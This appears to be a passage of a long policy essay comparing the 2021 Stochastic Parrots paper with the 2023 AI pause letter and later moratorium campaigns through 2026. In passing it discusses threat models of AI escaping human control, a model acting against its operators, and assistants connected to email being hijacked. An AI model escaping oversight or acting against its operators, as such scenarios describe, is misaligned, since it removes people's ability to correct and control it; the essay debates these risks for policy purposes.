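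Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. A system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Prosecutors must meet this standard of proof in criminal trials, and here developers would presumably have to prove that their systems were safe. A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but those say only that a system should pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier standard to meet. The letter doesn't name a body to decide whether a system met the standard, or explain what would happen if the experts hadn't agreed on any protocols after six months.

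Under the proposed pause, existing systems could stay in use and most AI research could continue. The signers described the pause as a step back from a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", a phrase that would fit in the 2021 paper. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks, auditing, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

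The letter's first footnote lists twelve works, including the 2021 paper and DeepMind's 2021 list of risks, by Weidinger and colleagues. Several of the others, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, are about machines that escape human control. The four questions that the signers put to the public are similarly mixed. Two concern propaganda and the loss of jobs, and the other two concern "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation.

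By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute.

### The authors' reply

Bender went through the letter paragraph by paragraph on Twitter soon after it came out. She called much of it hype, but she agreed with more of it than her tone suggested:

| In the letter | Bender's answer |
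|---|---|
| Laboratories are in an out-of-control race | True, but none of them is building a "digital mind" |
| Nobody can understand the systems | Researchers could understand them better if laboratories disclosed their training data, designs and training methods |
| Nobody can reliably control them | Their makers could, by not offering them to everyone as a source of bad information |
| Governments should require watermarks | Yes, and people should always be able to tell when text, images or voices are synthetic |
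| There should be liability for "AI-caused harm" | Yes, but it should fall on the people and companies that deploy the systems |
| Governments should fund technical safety research | Public funding is welcome, but fields that study the effects of these systems should come first |

Emily Bender said that she and her co-authors had objected in 2020 to the rush towards ever larger language models, but that the risks had never been about AI that was "too powerful".

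On 31 March, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell replied jointly in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after Google. The three colleagues who had taken their names off the paper were not part of the reply. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as singling out watermarking and records of where media come from, which they said they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas and steered the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds".

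PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces the three harms the 2021 authors wanted people to discuss instead: companies exploiting workers and taking huge amounts of data to make products that enrich a few firms; the spread of synthetic media, which reproduces oppression and pollutes the information people rely on; and the concentration of power in a few hands. The second continues the 2021 paper's argument about generated text, while labour and corporate power were minor themes there at most. Energy, which came first in the 2021 paper, is not among the three, though Bender had included it in her thread.

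The authors also attacked the institute's outlook, which they called longtermist. Longtermism is the view that decisions now should give heavy weight to the welfare of the enormous number of people who may live in the future. In their reply, as quoted in *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), they accused this view of ignoring actual harms. But criticizing the institute's philosophy doesn't show that its proposal was bad, and a person with no interest in the far future can still worry about losing control of a machine within ten years.

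The 2021 authors mainly demanded regulation that focused on transparency, accountability and protecting workers from exploitation. They held that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", and that a phrase like "digital minds" helps companies avoid blame by suggesting that the machine is responsible. They wrote that the AI race was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", and that companies ran it for profit. On that view a six-month pause is an odd remedy, because the companies would have the same motive when it ended.

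### Mitchell's objection and Tegmark's answer

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

The open letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" could refer to parameters, training computation or ability, and these don't always increase together, as Chinchilla had shown by outperforming the larger Gopher. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computation used to train it, so a rival couldn't have compared its own plans with either. Ability is no easier to use as a limit, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained. The signers came closest to a workable limit when they quoted OpenAI's suggestion to limit the growth of "compute used for creating new models". An inspector can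 check a limit on computation before training starts, but the letter didn't set one, so nobody could have verified the pause.

Mitchell also said that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people didn't have.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, told Reuters that people had misread the footnote: "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." The citation doesn't meet that reasonable standard, because the sentence is about the risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" and the 2021 paper is about language models, which its authors thought worked without any reference to meaning. Bender has since pointed out that the paper uses the term "AI" only once. The citation would have been fine for a sentence about the risks of large language models.

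The other cited researchers were divided. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She objected that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to make such dangers worse. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in California, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating.

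### Kapoor and Narayanan on the wrong kind of remedy

The most detailed criticism came from the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, they agreed that misinformation, harm to workers and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that the signers had chosen a speculative version of each and overlooked the version already hurting people.

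The signers asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that getting people to see propaganda had always been harder than writing it. They were more worried about ordinary users who trust a model too much. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to move power from workers to companies well before it made anyone obsolete. They cited the artists whose work had trained image generators without payment and the workers who had filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for under $2 an hour. They answered the fear of runaway machines by saying that assistants connected to email and other software could already be hacked.

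They called the letter an example of "criti-hype", criticism that advertises what it criticises. They wrote that the letter took OpenAI's account of GPT-4's abilities at face value and gave companies an excuse to keep their models secret. OpenAI had cited the danger of propaganda as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4.

The signers compared AI with human cloning and other research that society has halted. Kapoor and Narayanan's last argument was that language models were too cheap, and the know-how too widespread, for this kind of containment to work. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA, about as capable as GPT-3, took up 4 GB and ran on a 2020 laptop. Kapoor and Narayanan recommended using consumer-protection law to regulate the products built on models, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant.

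Parts of this have aged badly. They wrote that model size was no longer the main source of new capability and that the signers exaggerated what models could do. After the machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026, a forecast of systems that compete with people at intellectual work no longer looks like hype. The laptop example is also weaker than they thought. Nobody can recall a finished model once people have copied it, but the proposed pause applied to training the next and strongest models, which only a few companies could afford.

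Their strongest point is that a pause on training does nothing about models already in use. CNET's tool would have kept making mistakes during the six months, and the artists would still have gone unpaid. The non-profit Data & Society drew a similar conclusion in *AI Harms Are Already Here*, which pointed readers to the authors' statement and urged the US government to put its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into law.

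### The argument for one brake

Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Supporters of a pause can add that the two kinds of harm have a common cause. A company that fears falling three months behind a rival will cut back on documenting its data, testing for bias, and checking whether its model can be controlled. Slowing every company at once would relieve the pressure to cut back on all of this work. Bender and colleagues had complained in 2021 that institutions were competing over model size, and Bender accepted the letter's description of an out-of-control race.

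The letter called for auditors, watermarks and liability, which are useful against a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as well as against a system that might escape control. A signer didn't have to believe in digital minds to want these policies. Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for arguing that language models are unreliable, and Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, both signed the letter.

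Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, interviewed early signers that spring about their reasons. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they report that some hoped mainly to hurry regulators, who tend to respond slowly to new technology. Others wanted to correct the public picture of AI, which they thought presented it as either an existential threat or a miracle cure. For these signers, the pause was partly a way to get attention, so its vague threshold mattered less to them than to Mitchell.

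They were right that law is slow. The EU's rule on training-data summaries first applied more than two years after the letter, and regulators couldn't enforce it for another year. A six-month pause would have covered only a small part of that time.

Hendrycks's argument about unlikely disasters differs in depending on the size of the possible loss. If there were one chance in a thousand that a technology would kill all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives, more than enough to justify a six-month delay. But nobody has a reliable way of choosing between one in a thousand, one in ten and one in a billion. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors would put the probability close to zero for language models, so they would see no reason to make the calculation.

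In Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, the journalist Casey Newton favoured slowing down but thought some of the criticisms worthwhile, including Bender's point that talk of doom makes AI companies look powerful. He also mentioned the embarrassment of signatures from people who hadn't signed. His view is defensible, since a pause can be a good idea even if an argument for it is bad.

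Critics also claimed that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that "sci-fi worries" had diverted resources from real risks, but gave no figures. The EU adopted its rules on training data after the letter, so lawmakers could evidently address present harms while people argued about extinction.

### From a pause to a prohibition

No public and verifiable pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. The next big statement, in May 2023, was a single sentence putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It didn't ask for a pause or commit its signatories to anything, so company leaders could sign it. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

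Bender answered this one too, with Alex Hanna, who had criticised "scale thinking" in 2020 and now worked at DAIR. In Scientific American that August, they listed harms that were already happening, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and wage theft through management software. They argued that these harms were the real threat of AI, not an imagined power to wipe out humanity.

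On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much tougher demand than its earlier one. Its 30-word statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The signers were a mixed group, as the title of Nolan (2025) shows: *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*.

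The new demand has no expiry date. One of its signers, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, who also signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Both descriptions are possible because the prohibition's effect depends on the conditions for lifting it. It would work like a licensing rule if scientists could soon agree on a safe method, but it would be permanent if they never agreed. The statement doesn't specify how large a majority makes a consensus or how anyone would measure buy-in.

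The institute's own poll gives some idea of the second condition. It found that 64% of Americans thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark said that 95% don't want "a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone outside the 5% as an opponent. The 64%, still a clear majority, is the better guide.

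The announcement of the 2025 statement names dozens of supporters, none of them an author of the 2021 paper.

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute helped launch the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which came much closer to the authors' concerns. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) describes the coalition behind it as one of faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations. The declaration has five headings. One, on keeping humans in charge, repeats the prohibition on superintelligence, with the same two conditions, and demands that powerful systems have an off-switch. Others cover avoiding the concentration of power and holding AI companies accountable, two things the authors had said were missing in 2023. The declaration also calls for independent oversight, review before development begins, and honesty about what systems can do.

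*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists among its endorsers the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, along with groups that campaign for a pause, such as Pause AI and ControlAI. Rotenberg's centre is also listed, but DAIR is not. Even so, the declaration is the best evidence that people worried about wages or online abuse can work with people worried about extinction, provided neither group has to adopt the other's theory of what AI is.

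### Requests from inside the companies

Until 2026, most of the pressure to slow down came from outside the leading laboratories. In July of that year, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

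The signers asked for a way to pause training but did not call for a pause. Their statement contains no threshold, date or commitment by their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said when he signed that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jared Kaplan, whose scaling curves had helped persuade developers to build bigger models in 2020.

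Laura Weidinger, now at Google, also signed, although DeepMind's 2021 report had expressed optimism about reducing the risks it listed. Commenting on the 2026 statement, Weidinger wrote that a "mindless race" without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest makes it harder to introduce AI deliberately. The comment doesn't mention extinction or digital minds, and most of it is close to what Bender has argued. So at least one leading researcher on present-day harms now accepts that those harms may warrant control over the pace of development. Gebru and Bender could hardly have signed this statement, since neither works for a frontier company.

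By early September the US senator Bernie Sanders went further, calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded by asking what the pause would be for and arguing that it could make an AI takeover more likely. The 2023 signers wanted a pause so that safety protocols could be written, but Patel could fairly ask why anyone should expect better protocols after a halt than during development, when researchers have the newest systems to study.

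Later that month Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, his competitors Altman and Musk agreed, and all three wanted stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight. Their agreement removes one obstacle, since each could previously blame the others for the pace, but it leaves open who should slow down first and how anyone would check.

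Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training at a *New York Times* DealBook event in November 2026, where the main dispute was over checking compliance. Max Hodak, founder of the brain-implant company Science Corporation, replied that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

The amount of surveillance needed depends on the number of sites where a forbidden training run could take place. Today those are large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But as training methods improve, smaller sites could be enough. For example, if a forbidden run needs 100,000 chips now and researchers halve that number every year, about 3,000 chips would be enough after five years, and inspectors would have to watch far more buildings. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a short pause but much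 stronger against a prohibition that might last for decades.

### Gebru and Bender in 2026

The calls from company leaders have only strengthened Gebru's suspicions. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms* (2026) summarises her argument in September, close to that of 2023, that stories of extinction distract from present harms and from the people responsible for them. In October, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she told the news programme Democracy Now! that Musk, Altman and Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, so as to avoid liability under existing laws (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). She called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

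Timnit Gebru discussed this history in November in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She recalled that in 2015 she asked Musk why he feared AI more than climate change, and he answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human. She described the pause letter as one of a series of such warnings that wealthy men issue every few years. She thinks their hidden message is that AI will bring utopia if these men control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

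Regulatory capture is a real danger. A licensing system that only the richest companies could afford would protect them from competitors, and the employees' statement leaves the design of the brake open enough to allow that. But Gebru uses the same motive to explain opposite behavior. She told Duran that companies had been playing up the danger ahead of their stock-market listings, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to list. If the same motive fits both, neither can count as evidence for it. That motive also can't explain why teachers' unions, or academics with no shares to sell, support a prohibition on superintelligence.

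Bender makes a similar argument. In May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", which drew attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The word "unsubstantiated" has become much harder to defend since the machine-checked proofs of that autumn. Her complaint about distraction doesn't depend on whether the claims are unsubstantiated, because a powerful system can use just as much electricity and underpaid labour as a weak one.

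Neither of them has come closer to supporting a pause for the campaigners' reasons, and their demands have changed less than the technology has. In *Timnit Gebru*, a June interview for *Scientific American*, Satyanarayana (2026) asked Gebru about the state of American science. Gebru called her own field "corporate-driven and sloppy", and complained that researchers were neglecting basic practices such as transparency, documentation and keeping test questions out of the training data. She wanted funding that didn't come from corporations or the military. She named Te Hiku Media, a small organisation in New Zealand that builds language revival tools on a modest budget, when asked what made her optimistic.

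## The two kinds of caution applied to the same systems

A laboratory could do everything Gebru and Bender ask for and still alarm the people who signed the pause letter, and it could satisfy those signers without recording where its training text came from.

The middle column below combines the 2021 paper's steps on cost, its cap on data and its condition for imitating humans.

| | The 2021 paper | The pause letter |
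|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planning a dataset or a large model; building anything meant to pass for human | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Harm feared | Emissions, prejudice, abuse, misplaced trust in fluent text | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation |
| Evidence offered | Energy estimates, tests of existing models, a wrongful arrest, some forecasts | Two reports on GPT-4's abilities; books and papers that mostly make predictions |
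| Who must prove what | Developers satisfy themselves that they know their data and that the benefits outweigh the harm | Developers satisfy outside experts that a system is safe beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Who enforces it | Nobody; it is advice to researchers | The laboratories, in a way others can verify, or else governments |
| How long it lasts | Indefinitely, as a way of working | At least six months |
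| What lifts it | Good records and a favourable balance; for imitating humans, an understanding of the effects | Shared safety protocols that outside experts audit |

The rules also differ for small projects. The Future of Life Institute wrote that developers should be confident of a powerful system's good effects before building it, and that this confidence should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects", so a weak model needs little justification. Weighing costs against benefits works in much the same way, but the 2021 cap on data applies whenever a dataset's makers don't know what is in it, even if the finished model can do very little.

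### Four verdicts

| System | 2021 rule | Pause rule | What the "bright line" on imitating humans changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Fails on data | Passes | Adds an objection to some uses of the model |
| Small model, undocumented web text | Fails on data | Passes | Adds an objection if the model poses as a person |
| Highly capable model, documented data, low-carbon power | Passes if the benefits are large enough | Fails | Can turn the pass into a fail |
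| Frontier model of 2026 | Fails on data | Fails | Adds an objection to the chatbot |

GPT-3 fails the rule on data collection because OpenAI trained it on web text that nobody had thoroughly documented. Bender and colleagues note that OpenAI's model card for GPT-3 mentioned that internet text overrepresents young people and rich countries. OpenAI therefore knew about the general problem, but a warning published with a finished model doesn't satisfy a rule about what data to collect. The 552 tonnes of emissions would not have ruled the model out, because a large enough benefit could outweigh them.

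The pause rule allows GPT-3 because it is weaker than GPT-4. This result depends on when the letter was written, since the signers set their limit at the strongest model then available. If they had written in early 2020 and set the limit at GPT-2, GPT-3 would have been among the first models they stopped. As for the bright line, GPT-3 continued whatever text it received and was not itself an attempt to pass for a person. The bot that used it to post on Reddit was closer to such an attempt.

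For the second case, suppose a company wants to sort letters from tenants and trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of undocumented web text. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes

6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations

or about one 2,600th of GPT-3's total. With GPT-3's chips and grid, that would use half a megawatt-hour and emit 0.2 tonnes of CO2e, so cost hardly matters. But the text amounts to some 15 billion words, which would take one person 500 working years to read, and the company has no records to consult instead. The model fails the 2021 rule. The remedy is fairly cheap, because the company could take its 20 billion tokens from a documented collection such as the Common Pile.

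The same model easily passes the pause rule, even if it marks down tenants who write in African American English. The signers also wanted auditing and liability, which might help those tenants later, but the pause itself would not have affected the model. If the company let tenants believe a person was answering their letters, the 2021 paper would give a second reason to object, but the pause rule would still not apply.

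Nobody has built the third system, as far as public records show. Suppose training it takes 50,000 megawatt-hours, about forty times as much as GPT-3. This would emit about 2,850 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent on a grid as clean as the one that supplied BLOOM, compared with about 21,000 on the grid that Patterson's team assumed for GPT-3. Bender and colleagues would still count some harm from the cleaner electricity, since they write that renewable energy also harms the environment and cite a newspaper report on 14 million trees cut down in Scotland to make way for wind farms. But their steps on cost and data would let the developer go ahead if the records were complete and the benefit were large enough.

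The pause rule forbids this model if it is more powerful than GPT-4, wherever the electricity comes from. Good records of the training text would help a little, because auditors could check whether it included instructions for making weapons, but no one could learn from those records how the model will behave.

The bright line matters most in this third case. A model that only writes mathematical proofs for a program to check doesn't imitate anybody, so it still doesn't cross the line. But if the developer gives the model a first name and a friendly manner and offers it as a companion, somebody has to study the likely effects on users before the work begins. Bender and colleagues also wanted developers to choose tasks concrete enough to design together with the communities affected. A general-purpose model has no such task, so they might object to it even without the friendly manner.

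GPT-6 Astra, used here as the example of a 2026 frontier model, fails the 2021 rule because OpenAI's summary of the training data names only one large public dataset and gives no breakdown by language. It also fails the pause rule if that rule is interpreted by its purpose. The letter's signers wanted a six-month pause in order to reach a standard of safety, and no developer has shown outside experts that a model like this is safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Read literally, the letter doesn't cover later models, because a pause starting in March 2023 would have ended that September.

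OpenAI could fix the first failure by publishing its sources, but that would do almost nothing about the second. In August 2026 Sam Altman announced that the company had temporarily paused some training, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). The signers wanted far more than a partial pause at one company.

### What the rules have in common

Both groups objected to a race between laboratories, and both wanted developers to plan carefully before training. Bender and colleagues urged "careful planning" before anyone builds a dataset or a model. The signers of the pause letter quoted principles from an earlier conference at Asilomar, California, which said that advanced AI should be planned for with care and resources to match its importance. They also endorsed OpenAI's remark that future systems might need independent review before training starts.

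A single document, completed before training, could therefore serve both kinds of caution. It would contain an energy estimate, the data sources, a list of the people affected, and evidence that the developer can control the resulting model. Developers now usually wait until release to report, which is too late for either purpose.

Both rules also shift some of the burden to developers. The 2021 advice lets a company judge its own work, while the signers were stricter and wanted auditors with the authority to judge it. Bender and colleagues were much more specific about what a developer should write down, and an auditor would need those records as well as the authority.

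### Speculative harm and well-documented danger

The 2021 authors objected that the pause letter was about imagined harm. This objection was largely fair in 2023. The signers could cite a study of how language models might affect jobs, but for loss of control they relied on theory. The proofs of autumn 2026 support the signers' forecast about what machines would be able to do, but don't show that people will lose control of those machines. The signers also gave no date or probability, so the years since then without a catastrophe don't refute them.

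A harm can be speculative and still justify precautions, especially if nobody could undo it. Bender and colleagues reasoned this way about fake crowds of extremists and the effects of machines that imitate people. A more serious problem with the pause rule is that nobody can say when a developer has met it. Experts disagree about how likely a disaster is, so they are unlikely to agree on when doubt about a system's safety is no longer reasonable.

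The opposite criticism is that the 2021 rule would let a dangerous system through if it ran on clean energy and its data were documented. For example, a model trained on openly licensed program code, with a record for every file, in a building that runs on hydropower could still be excellent at breaking into hospital computers, and there would be no reason in its energy or data records to stop it.

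The rest of the 2021 procedure gives the developer another chance to notice a danger from people who misuse the model. Patients are indirect stakeholders, a team imagining the project's failure might well think of a cyberattack, and the paper tells researchers to look for harmful uses of helpful technology. The procedure is much less likely to reveal a danger from a model that acts against its own operators. The reproach is right on that point, because a pre-mortem only covers failures that somebody in the room is willing to imagine, and Bender and Gebru have called this failure a distraction.

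### The campaign to stop new data centres

Bender and colleagues put environmental harm first, but they never asked anyone to stop building language models because of it. In October 2025 the American environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a nationwide moratorium on new data centres on environmental grounds. One of its directors told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed the idea "out of hand".

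In December 2025, Food & Water Watch and more than two hundred other organisations sent Congress a letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!*. They wanted data centre construction to stop until the government had adequate regulations. They warned that if the number of data centres tripled in five years, the buildings would use as much electricity as 30 million households and as much cooling water as 18.5 million households. They added that 56% of data centres' electricity came from fossil fuels, and that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

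Some of the letter's claims are weaker than they sound. The signers blamed data centres for most of a 21.3% rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024, which they said was "drastically outpacing inflation". US consumer prices rose by about 16% over those years, and the signers gave no evidence of how much of the difference was due to data centres. Better figures are hard to get. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that estimates vary greatly because analysts lack the companies' own data. Researchers who study training text also complain that they lack data from the companies.

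Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth signed, along with many local groups that had fought pipelines, fracking or nuclear waste. No organisation known for campaigning about loss of control signed, and neither did Gebru's institute.

Senator Bernie Sanders combined the two kinds of worry. In February 2026, after Denver's mayor announced a moratorium, Sanders issued a statement titled *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. He began with land, water and electricity, moved on to jobs, and ended with experts' fear that AI could "escape human control". A month later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Its opening findings quote the 2023 pause letter at length, and also quote the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

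The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring government approval of AI products before release and giving workers a share of the gains. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising anyone's bills, worsening climate change or taking subsidies, and let the communities affected reject them. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

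The bill covers any site used for AI at scale, and also sites above 20 megawatts with certain kinds of equipment. The megawatt threshold improves on the pause letter because an inspector can measure it, whereas nobody could have measured "more powerful than GPT-4". But companies could still train models in their existing data centres, including all four of the models above. The bill would require quarterly reports on each site's energy, water and emissions, but not on training data. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

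The campaign kept growing, and in June more than 520 organisations signed a new letter. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes one signatory, a doctors' group in Pennsylvania, asking for a "precautionary approach". The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's effects on society, recommends a time-limited moratorium in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* so that states and towns can write rules.

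### What passed

New York went furthest. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for very large ("hyperscale") new data centres for up to a year. WebWire carried the announcement in *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The legislature had already passed a bill with a one-year moratorium, but she chose to act on her own, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. Her reasons were local, and King (2026) quotes her on utility bills, water and noise in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*.

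Other governors hesitated, but by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). The local measures below come from *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026), except San Jose's, which comes from *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium* (Menconi, 2026).

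| City | 2026 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Marshalltown, Iowa | August | Four-month pause on applications |
| Memphis, Tennessee | October | 135-day pause, after an 18-month version failed in a 6–6 tie |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | November | Existing pause extended to June 2027 |
| Boise, Idaho | November | Moratorium on "mega data centers" |
| San Jose, California | November | Temporary ban while the city writes standards |

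Boise's moratorium was fully precautionary, because the city had no applications for such a data centre when it acted. Voters were at least as firm as councils. Greenwood cites a count by Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, of 47 local measures that voters had decided by 4 November, 46 of them in favour of tighter control. These votes don't measure national opinion, because they were held only where somebody had already put the subject on the ballot. But a Fox News poll quoted by Axios found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

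Almost all of these measures are temporary, and their value depends on the rules that follow. Some New York lawmakers already consider the state's pause too weak. In December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a bill with strict regulations was on its way to the governor.

A local pause can protect a town's water supply and electricity bills, but it may do nothing to limit the climate change that threatens the Maldives. Nat Purser, a policy advocate, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that construction moves elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, but building continued to boom in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Moving can also increase emissions. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours.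 If a moratorium pushes it from a grid that emits 0.2 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour to one that emits 0.4 kg, its emissions double from about 175,000 tonnes a year to 350,000.

### Whether people worried about control joined in

Both kinds of caution appeared in campaigns against data centres. More than 800 groups in 49 US states were fighting planned data centres by June, and Spotlight PA (2026) found that opponents' motives ranged from light pollution to existential fears about AI. A photograph in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, 2026) shows marchers in London with a "Pull the plug" banner against both data centres and unregulated AI. In *World leaders*, a petition to freeze construction, Greenpeace UK complains of "risky, unregulated AI products" but sets conditions only on climate, water and communities.

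Purser takes AI risk seriously but thinks the federal bill is a mistake. The bill regulates buildings to limit computing power and thereby slow down AI, and Purser argues that each step loses some of the effect. Purser also doubts that the local pauses have much to do with AI safety, since Denver's was about land and electricity. A reader commented on Purser's essay that the bill was useful for building a coalition, because people worried about their household bills or jobs would hear about the other risks from somebody who took their concerns seriously.

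There is little sign of that so far among politicians. In March, the bill's sponsors wanted to protect "the future of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", although she still spoke of "existential harm".

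By August, Sanders was asking AI companies to stop building machines that people can't control. Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they agreed, and none endorsed the idea. Meanwhile, candidates of both parties, including the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania, had backed pauses on data centres. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, asked what would come after a pause and then talked about energy. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed out that the congresswoman was leading the data centre bill in the House, but declined to comment on halting the technology.
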